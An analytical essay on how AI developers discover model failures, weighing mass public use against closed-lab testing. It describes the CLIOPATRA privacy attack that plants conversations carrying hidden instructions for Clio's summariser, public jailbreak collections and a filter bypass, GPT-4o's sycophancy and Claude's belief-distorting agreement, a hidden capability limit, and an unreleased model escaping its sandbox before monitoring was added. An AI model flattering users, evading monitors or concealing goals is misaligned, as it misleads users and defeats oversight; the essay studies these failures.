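For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This has exposed misuse that no single conversation would reveal. For example, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, because it knew its testers couldn't have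 thought of everything.

Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its filters. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and analysts looked for groups of conversations where the score and the filters disagreed. The filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

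Most of these discoveries concern what users were doing, not errors in Claude's answers. A false medical claim in an ordinary conversation about headaches would normally be grouped with other conversations about headaches. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't find a single extreme case, since it only identifies patterns across many conversations, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. Clio is therefore most useful to a company with enough users for even an unusual problem to form a group. At a closed lab, a failure with p of one in a million would produce about one conversation a week, which would probably disappear into a larger group.

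The privacy protection also has weaknesses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio filled with real public conversations and invented medical ones. Their attacker knows a target's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. Suppose Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker submits 49 copies of a message that resembles the target's and contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the summaries. If the target's conversation joins the group, the group reaches 50, so Clio keeps it and the summary may name the illness. The attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it produced an answer.

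Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study how people use Claude, and it reported that hired testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could plant conversations to expose somebody. They prefer formal privacy guarantees, which a system named URANIA offers. Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system, where an attacker might need to insert a very large number of conversations.

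A closed lab could avoid much of this trade-off by making full inspection a condition of using its model. Secrecy could still limit review, since a reviewer may lack clearance for the project that a conversation is about. But commercial companies also miss conversations because of their users' choices. The ChatGPT study, for example, excluded users who had opted out of sharing data for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations.

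### AI judges that look for worsening moods

OpenAI has developed a way to search for ChatGPT's mistakes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) starts from the idea that people react when a chatbot fails them, sometimes without realising it. Language models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, quote the evidence and describe the effect on the user. Software then groups these diagnoses to find common themes.

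Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful but weak clue. Suppose that moods worsen in a tenth of conversations, and that violations occur in 2% of those and 1% of the rest. A reviewer who reads only the worsening conversations will find violations twice as often as one who reads only the rest, but will miss more than 80% of all violations. Sheahan doesn't give the actual rates, so the real share could be higher or lower.

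Sometimes the user had already explained what was wrong. One person asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could mean either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and didn't suggest a backup. The user ran the code, lost all the data and came back annoyed. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint, because the request was ambiguous and the code did what ChatGPT meant it to do. In another case, a user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and named a different earthquake, then insisted that there had been no recent one in the user's area. In both cases the user supplied a fact that the judge could not have got from ChatGPT's answer alone.

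Other failures showed up only over a whole conversation. ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking the user whether it should continue, when it could have done the next step. In some conversations the judges found violations that seemed imperceptible to the users, so r doesn't have to depend on users recognising a failure. But the search still won't select a conversation unless the user's mood changes for some reason.

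OpenAI checked the method by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o. From conversation text alone, the judges found that GPT-5 was less warm and made fewer untrue statements, which matched what users and the company had already reported. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the judges can find known problems. In a separate test against human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than two older OpenAI models, o3 and o1. Sheahan infers that such searches will improve as models do. Bad behaviour was more common in the test than in real use, so judges would probably raise more false alarms per real failure in practice.

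A closed lab could run the same software on its own logs. Its bigger problem would be having too few conversations to search, and too few users whose reactions reveal failures. A search for worsening moods would also miss failures that users enjoy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to undermine people's judgment or independence got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

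### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was a failure of this kind, and the company's channels gave conflicting signals about it.

The fault began in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including improvements to memory and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The Times was told more bluntly that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

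The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected ratings for years, had apparently not trained on them in this way before. It isn't clear how new this was. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it used ratings to shape its models' behaviour in general, and blamed the episode on too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI then tried the remaining candidates on a small share of users, and one, known internally as HH, was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back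 every day.

The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone were less happy, though accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the failure before the public saw it. Both accounts agree that the company then chose to follow good numbers from users over its testers' impressions.

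OpenAI started releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The most vocal of them immediately complained about absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

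This case is weaker evidence for mass deployment than it looks. The public exposed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed, but people ran into the fault almost at once, so p must have been fairly high and a much smaller group would soon have met it too. The users in the A/B test had surely met it already, but the test recorded only that they liked it, so r was close to zero however many of them there were. After release, people could describe what was wrong and compare examples. A few hundred outspoken testers could have done the same, and a closed lab could recruit them. OpenAI promised afterwards to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give it direct feedback before a launch.

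The public gave the company a reason to act, which the testers couldn't. The company had overruled its experts, but it reversed itself within three days of an embarrassing outcry. At a closed lab, a few uneasy testers might have been the only warning, and a manager who liked the model could have dismissed them indefinitely.

On the other hand, a closed lab would have been less likely to create this problem. It would have no public ratings to train on and no figures on daily return visits to weigh against its experts' judgment. It might still train on ratings from its own staff, who can enjoy flattery as much as the public does. But a company that sells a chatbot has a financial incentive to give weight to users' approval, and OpenAI still had that incentive after April. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal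 of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI has promised to block a launch over behaviour such as sycophancy even when A/B results look good, which would mean acting against that incentive.

The rollback also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. HH lasted less than a week, but GPT-4o remained the default until August. OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. By November the company was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which it had not been doing when the strange emails arrived in March.

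## Which failures ordinary users expose and which they do not

Users could see the sycophantic update's flattery, but many failures are harder to spot. Sometimes only an expert would recognise the mistake, or the person affected is pleased with the answer, or the model hides what it is doing. Mass use raises n, the number of uses, for all of these failures, but r, the reporting rate, varies greatly by type.

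### Jailbreaks

People who write jailbreaks are trying to make a model fail, and many of them tell others when they succeed. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, and 803 accounts posted at least one of these.

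Most of these people were not dedicated attackers. Of the 803 accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average. If no two accounts posted the same prompt, the one-time contributors supplied about 45% of the collection and the 28 enthusiasts about 18%. A closed lab could hire 28 enthusiasts, but it would have more trouble replacing hundreds of people who each had one idea. (It isn't clear which group wrote the most effective jailbreaks, so a small team might lose less than these shares suggest.)

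Shen and colleagues then tried the jailbreaks on six models, using 107,250 test samples covering 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. So a jailbreak could be public for months without OpenAI stopping it, either because nobody there had seen it or because they had no good fix.

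OpenAI eventually responded, and about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time on the version of ChatGPT it released in November 2023. But the most effective prompts still succeeded in 48% of attempts, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%.

Defences also go out of date as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023 by date and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained a detector every week on the newest requests, using its own verdicts as labels, so nobody had to label requests after the first month. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

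This works because most new jailbreaks resemble recent ones. It fails against a completely new kind of attack, for which Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor. Their test also somewhat favored the detector, because they assumed attackers weren't adapting to it.

Weekly retraining needs fresh attacks, which a closed lab wouldn't get from its own staff. But both research teams took their jailbreaks largely from public websites. A closed lab could also collect prompts there and try them on its own model, as long as the public has other chatbots to attack. The prompts would be less informative if the lab's model were far more capable than the public ones, or trained very differently.

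Casual users probably matter less for finding jailbreaks now than they did in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its team has found one in every system it tested, but the work is getting harder. For biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. A few hours won't stop a determined group, but most people who post a single jailbreak online probably wouldn't spend that long on it.

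In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies reports that differences in general capability account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. He credits developers' investment in safeguards instead. A closed lab therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, and it might invest less in safeguards if it trusts its users.

Specialists also made the most consequential recent discovery. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with filters meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around them. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

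In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed no unusual abilities, because much weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company benefits from that conclusion, though it named the models it tested. The repair took less than three weeks, but it targets one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

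### Needless refusals

Users notice overcautious filters immediately. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model. The company had expected many such mistakes because it deliberately set the filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. It didn't need users to discover the problem, but their requests could show where the filters blocked harmless requests most often.

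In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced a change that, in the company's tests, cut how often biology questions were switched to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic expected users to notice the difference in everyday questions, such as those about lab results or symptoms. A closed lab's staff would notice needless refusals just as quickly, but mainly in their own areas of work. If few of them asked about their health, the lab might never learn that its filters blocked such questions.

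### False statements and the people who can recognise them

A user can recognise a hallucination only if they know something that the model got wrong. The ChatGPT user who had just felt an earthquake could tell that the answer named the wrong one, but someone asking from another country would probably have believed it.

People mostly ask about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of the reply. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, discusses a related problem called Gell-Mann amnesia, in which newspaper readers find an article on their own subject full of errors but still trust the rest of the paper. Chatbot users may well do the same. An engineer who catches a mistake about bridges could still rely on the model for medical advice, where it may be no more accurate.

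Mass use helps because a few of the people who ask a question already know the answer. Suppose a model misstates an obscure tax rule and 10,000 people a year ask about it. If one in a hundred is an accountant who sees the error, and one in twenty of those accountants reports it, the company gets about five reports a year. That makes r 0.0005, far below the 0.01 in the worked example, but the company still learns of the mistake. If a closed lab's staff asked the same question ten times a year, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them was such an accountant.

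A closed lab could hire an accountant to check a thousand tax answers, which would probably be faster than waiting for complaints. Facts in reference works are even easier to check, since software can do much of the comparison. The lab would struggle more with facts that few people know and nobody has written down, such as which road into a village floods every winter. It also has to choose which subjects to check, whereas a large public asks about a very wide range of subjects without anyone planning it.

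### Harm in conversations that people like

Some conversations do harm gradually while the user remains satisfied. For the paper *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot was "disempowering" people. The researchers considered a person disempowered if their beliefs became less accurate, their value judgments stopped being their own, or their actions went against their values.

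A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. With only four levels, this is a fairly lenient test, and the researchers don't treat their rates as precise.

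According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

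When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it often did so by agreeing emphatically with something the user had proposed, and the user then built on its agreement. It seldom did so by inventing facts. Some people believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude accepted coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Most conversations that risked distorting beliefs got worse as they went on. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and so may miss patterns that develop over time.

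The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average for all three kinds of potential harm, but below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretting it. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average.

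Ratings can reveal some of this harm if users come to regret it and return to the same conversation to say so. They are nearly useless for detecting a delusion that the user still holds. The evidence is incomplete because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, a company that waited for complaints would miss many of the worst cases.

These failures aren't especially rare. If severe potential belief distortion occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, a lab would need only about 4,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This assumes the conversations resemble the public's and reviewers recognise every case. A sample that small would have been enough to discover the problem, although Anthropic needed a much larger one to measure the rates.

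A closed lab could therefore recruit a few thousand people to talk to its model about relationships or health. Reproducing a dependence that develops over months would be harder. The Claude study couldn't track that kind of dependence because it examined each conversation separately.

Continued public use did reveal a trend that a single trial couldn't. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, or its users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. Complaints about basic mistakes may also have declined as the model made fewer of them, leaving potentially harmful conversations as a larger share of those rated.

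Ordinary training may not repair the problem. Companies often train a chatbot with a preference model, a second model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers tested one at Anthropic with 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change how often such replies appeared. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, but it thinks that reducing it further won't be enough, because many users ask Claude to decide for them. It suggests developing safeguards that detect patterns across a user's conversations.

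### Dangerous abilities and deliberately poor work

Ordinary users may not discover that a model can help someone break into a computer network. Most people never ask for such help, and a criminal who gets it has reason to keep quiet. The ability isn't necessarily a failure, but a developer who doesn't know about it can't guard against its misuse.

Most of the evidence on dangerous abilities therefore comes from specialists who test for them. AISI found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time by 2025, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. A lab can measure this without releasing a model to the public, as long as it has suitable tasks and people who can judge the results. A government lab might have an advantage, since its staff can work with classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

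Users would also struggle to notice if a model deliberately did worse work than it could, because they rarely know how good the answer might have been. In a similar case in June 2026, the developer rather than the model chose the worse performance. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a policy in Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and behaviour) for Fable 5. When users made requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

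Critics learned of this limit from the system card. The model had been public for only two days, so users might have found the limit eventually, perhaps by giving the same work to a competitor's model. But they would have had trouble proving that a weak answer was deliberate. If a training fault had caused the model to underperform, the system card would have had no paragraph revealing it.

### Failures that a system conceals

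In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguishes two kinds of alignment failure: those that lead the system to try to prevent people from noticing and fixing them, and those that don't. A chatbot that gives an outdated answer about an earthquake isn't trying to hide the error. But a sufficiently capable model that accidentally acquired a goal in training might behave well whenever it is likely to be observed, so that its developers don't discover the goal and remove it.

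For a concealed failure, r depends on the model as well as on people's attention, and it may fall as models become more capable. Adding ordinary users does little to raise r. If a model misbehaves only when it has a chance to do serious damage unseen, a billion satisfactory conversations about recipes and homework are weak evidence that it is safe.

Kokotajlo argues that a single failure of this sort could be catastrophic once AI systems are broadly more capable than people and have wide access and responsibility. He expects at least a few such failures if companies develop AI in a hurry and automate much of the work, because nobody can reliably predict what goals training will produce or measure them afterwards. He notes that SpaceX understands its rockets far better than anyone understands a large AI model, and its Starship test flights still ended in explosions. He says he isn't confident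 about all this, and his forecast depends on AI progressing very quickly.

He is particularly worried about secrecy. In the project he imagines, only a few dozen people would judge whether the latest AI could be trusted, and the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each might leak. He proposes that companies publish their models' capabilities and a safety case (a detailed argument for why a system isn't dangerous), and that at least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety arguments and studying the models.

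This is an argument for many more experts, and it doesn't require a mass public. Ten thousand researchers is no more than the staff of the closed lab in the worked example. But that lab's staff would mostly use the model for their own work, while Kokotajlo wants people who are trying to prove the developers wrong. He accepts that openness would let some dangerous people learn things sooner. A closed lab that found this unacceptable could still clear a smaller group of outside critics, although it would then be choosing them itself.

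Wentworth's essay describes other ways learning from failure can break down. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and correct it. He argues that humanity will probably survive advanced AI if this loop works, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on cases where it doesn't. The loop can fail because the AI conceals problems, but it can also fail when the AI hides nothing. Somebody might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and never think to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Or the damage might take decades to show, as it did with leaded petrol, where no short laboratory test could have exposed it.

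Wentworth is especially critical of training models on human approval. He compares it to rewarding programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, and the customers are no better off. Similarly, a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball learned to place itself in front of the ball, so that human judges thought it had succeeded. Mass deployment exposes some failures, but it can also make others less visible because it gives a company more approval to train on.

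A commenter on the essay objected that Wentworth treats the loop as either working or failing. The commenter argued that training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it might still improve the odds overall. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain and engineers keep lists of bugs, so safety researchers add little by working on them. The commenter's point seems right, since partial repairs can matter. But Wentworth's reply is less reassuring for a closed lab, which has no paying customers and would have to deliberately create much of the pressure he expects to arise by itself.

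### Whether small failures can warn of large ones

Supporters of iterative deployment reasonably argue that it can still help with some of these failures. If developers improve their models in small steps, the first models to conceal something will probably do it clumsily, so people can catch them and learn what to look for before a more capable model hides things well. Even if ordinary use never reveals the worst failures directly, milder ones with the same cause might provide a warning.

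The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers such early warnings the biggest advantage of iterative deployment, but says they help only if developers use them to find the underlying problem. His example is an unreleased OpenAI model that got around the limits of its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran, during internal use in 2026. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added monitoring that could stop a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low-severity.

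Mowshowitz praised the pause and thought each measure worthwhile, but he objected that OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts and did little about why it made them. He called repeatedly patching the latest symptom a "time bomb", because a more capable model may find ways around the monitors too. He also pointed out that developers learned of many sandbox escapes because the models reported that they had finished their tasks, so a model that escaped for some other reason might not report it.

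Outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI's retraining changed the model's underlying behaviour. One way to test a repair is to check whether the failure returns in a form the repair didn't specifically cover. The 2023 fix for jailbreaks did badly on this test, since small changes in wording made many of the jailbreaks work again. The test is less informative for a concealed failure, because a model that had only learned to hide the behaviour better would also pass.

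OpenAI's warnings came from monitored use by its own staff before any public release, so a closed lab could receive similar warnings. The lab's managers would decide whether to look for the cause, and they might be under as much pressure as a company's managers to get the model working again.

| Kind of failure | What mass use adds | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | A wide range of harmless requests that filters wrongly block | How much misuse looser filters would allow |
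| Jailbreaks | Many people searching and publishing what works | Jailbreaks that people keep secret or that only experts would find |
| Hallucinations | Some users who know the subject or the place | Errors that nobody who asks can recognise |
| Harm that builds up over long conversations | Conversations about private life, and changes over time | Harm that users enjoy, unless the lab searches for it |
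| Dangerous abilities | Occasional traces of misuse in the logs | The most that a skilled person could do with the model |
| Deliberately poor work | Comparisons with other models | Whether a weak answer was deliberate |
| Failures that the model conceals | Perhaps some early, clumsy examples | Whether good behaviour would continue unobserved |

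## The harm done before a failure is found and fixed

A company usually learns of a failure because someone has run into it. More people may run into it while engineers fix it. The chance of receiving at least one report, calculated earlier, does not measure the harm to these people.

### Counting failures up to the repair

Suppose each occurrence of a failure has the same chance r of being reported, and let E be the average number of occurrences up to and including the first one reported. There is always a first occurrence, and with probability 1 − r nobody reports it, in which case an average of E more are needed. So E = 1 + (1 − r)E, which gives E = 1/r.

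This result doesn't depend on the number of users or on p. If r is 0.01, the failure happens 100 times on average before the company hears of it, whether people use the model a million or a billion times a week. Having more users only makes those 100 failures happen sooner.

After the report, the number of users matters a great deal. The failure goes on happening n × p times a week until the company repairs or withdraws the model. If that takes T weeks, the average total is

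1/r + npT

With a billion uses a week and a failure probability p of one in a million per use, each week of delay adds 1,000 failures. The table assumes a repair takes four weeks. In a staged release, 1% of the public gets the new model and everyone else keeps an older model without the fault.

| | Average wait for first report | Failures up to first report | Failures during repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
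| Full release, r = 0.01 | 17 hours | 100 | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| Full release, r = 0.1 | under 2 hours | 10 | 4,000 | 4,010 |
| Release to 1%, r = 0.01 | 10 weeks | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Release to 1%, r = 0.1 | 1 week | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Closed lab, r = 0.9 | 8 days | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Better reporting does little to reduce the harm from a full release, because nearly all the failures happen during the repair. Releasing the model to 1% of the public first avoids about 97% of them, but at r = 0.01 the company would wait ten weeks for its first report, and few companies would hold a product back that long. If it released the model to everyone after a week, the chance that it would have received a report by then is only 10%, compared with 63% at r = 0.1. Better reporting therefore makes staged release practical by shortening the stages.

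A larger user base mainly reveals failures sooner, which helps little unless the company can act equally fast. Sometimes it can, if an earlier version doesn't have the fault. OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of ChatGPT after the sycophantic update. With a repair that quick, the full release in the first row would cause about 240 failures instead of 4,100.

The formula counts failures without weighing how much harm each one does. It might be reasonable to accept a hundred wrong answers about a tax rule in order to discover the error, but not a hundred answers that encourage a suicidal person to harm themselves.

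### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

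If these small shares stayed the same until late February 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, they would represent 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will be suicidal or psychotic for other reasons, and some may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it. They can't calculate p from the estimates either, because the estimates include everyone in distress whom ChatGPT answered well.

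OpenAI's estimates are also rough. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. For instance, if a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.05%, most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

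In the same post, OpenAI claimed that a new version of GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, compared with the version it released in August. More than 170 clinicians had helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's replies. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from real use and the second from cases chosen to be hard. The clinicians agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time. The model probably improved substantially, though OpenAI set the standards and did the measuring, and nobody knows how many people the change protected.

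Growth in use can also offset much of the benefit of a repair. If the rate of bad replies falls by 65% and use then doubles, the number of bad replies falls by only 30%. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between April 2025 and September 2026.

One part of the repair should last, because OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for its future models. But it did so about seven months after the strange emails from users reached its leaders.

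### What families and states allege in court

Some families believe that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death. The best-known suit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025 after he died by suicide. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they allege that the product was defective, that it gave their son detailed instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn them of dangers it knew about.

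OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer that November, it blamed his misuse of the product. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he asked for help had ignored him. It accuses the family of quoting his conversations selectively. The logs it filed are sealed, so outsiders can't judge which side describes them accurately.

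Separately from the case, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was. This supports the claim that the product had faults of the kind the Raines describe, but it doesn't establish what caused their son's death.

A California court is now handling *Raine* together with similar suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight of the cases. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, a step courts normally take long before they decide what happened.

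The number of suits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds, especially to parents, that its products were safe.

Court orders in such cases can be mistaken for findings. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to facing two suits over the same events. The judge ruled that the suits differed enough for both to continue, but he didn't decide whether ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions.

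On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked for about three weeks, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. His former girlfriend alleges that he used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her, and that it fuelled his delusions about her. The order protects her while the court considers the case, and does not mean she has proved her allegations.

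Two recent suits suggest, if their allegations are true, that a fix can fail to reach some users. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping the medication completely. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She died on or about 12 February, and a medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy.

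OpenAI responded that the model was older and no longer available, and that newer models are better at recognising an emergency. It had made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, but did not remove GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. Anyone who stayed with GPT-4o therefore went another six months without the newer model's improvements.

The other suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over three months. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. OpenAI calls it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise a risk that becomes clear only over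 time.

The formula above assumes that reports arrive immediately, but lawsuits can take months. The Habib family sued 25 weeks after their son's death, and Wan's parents sued about 37 weeks after their daughter's death. OpenAI may have learned of the problems sooner in other ways. But if a lawsuit were a company's first warning, a 25-week delay would add 25,000 failures to the worked example before anyone started a repair.

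### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and built into his social network X. According to Newswav, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photos of real people, including by removing their clothes. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people.

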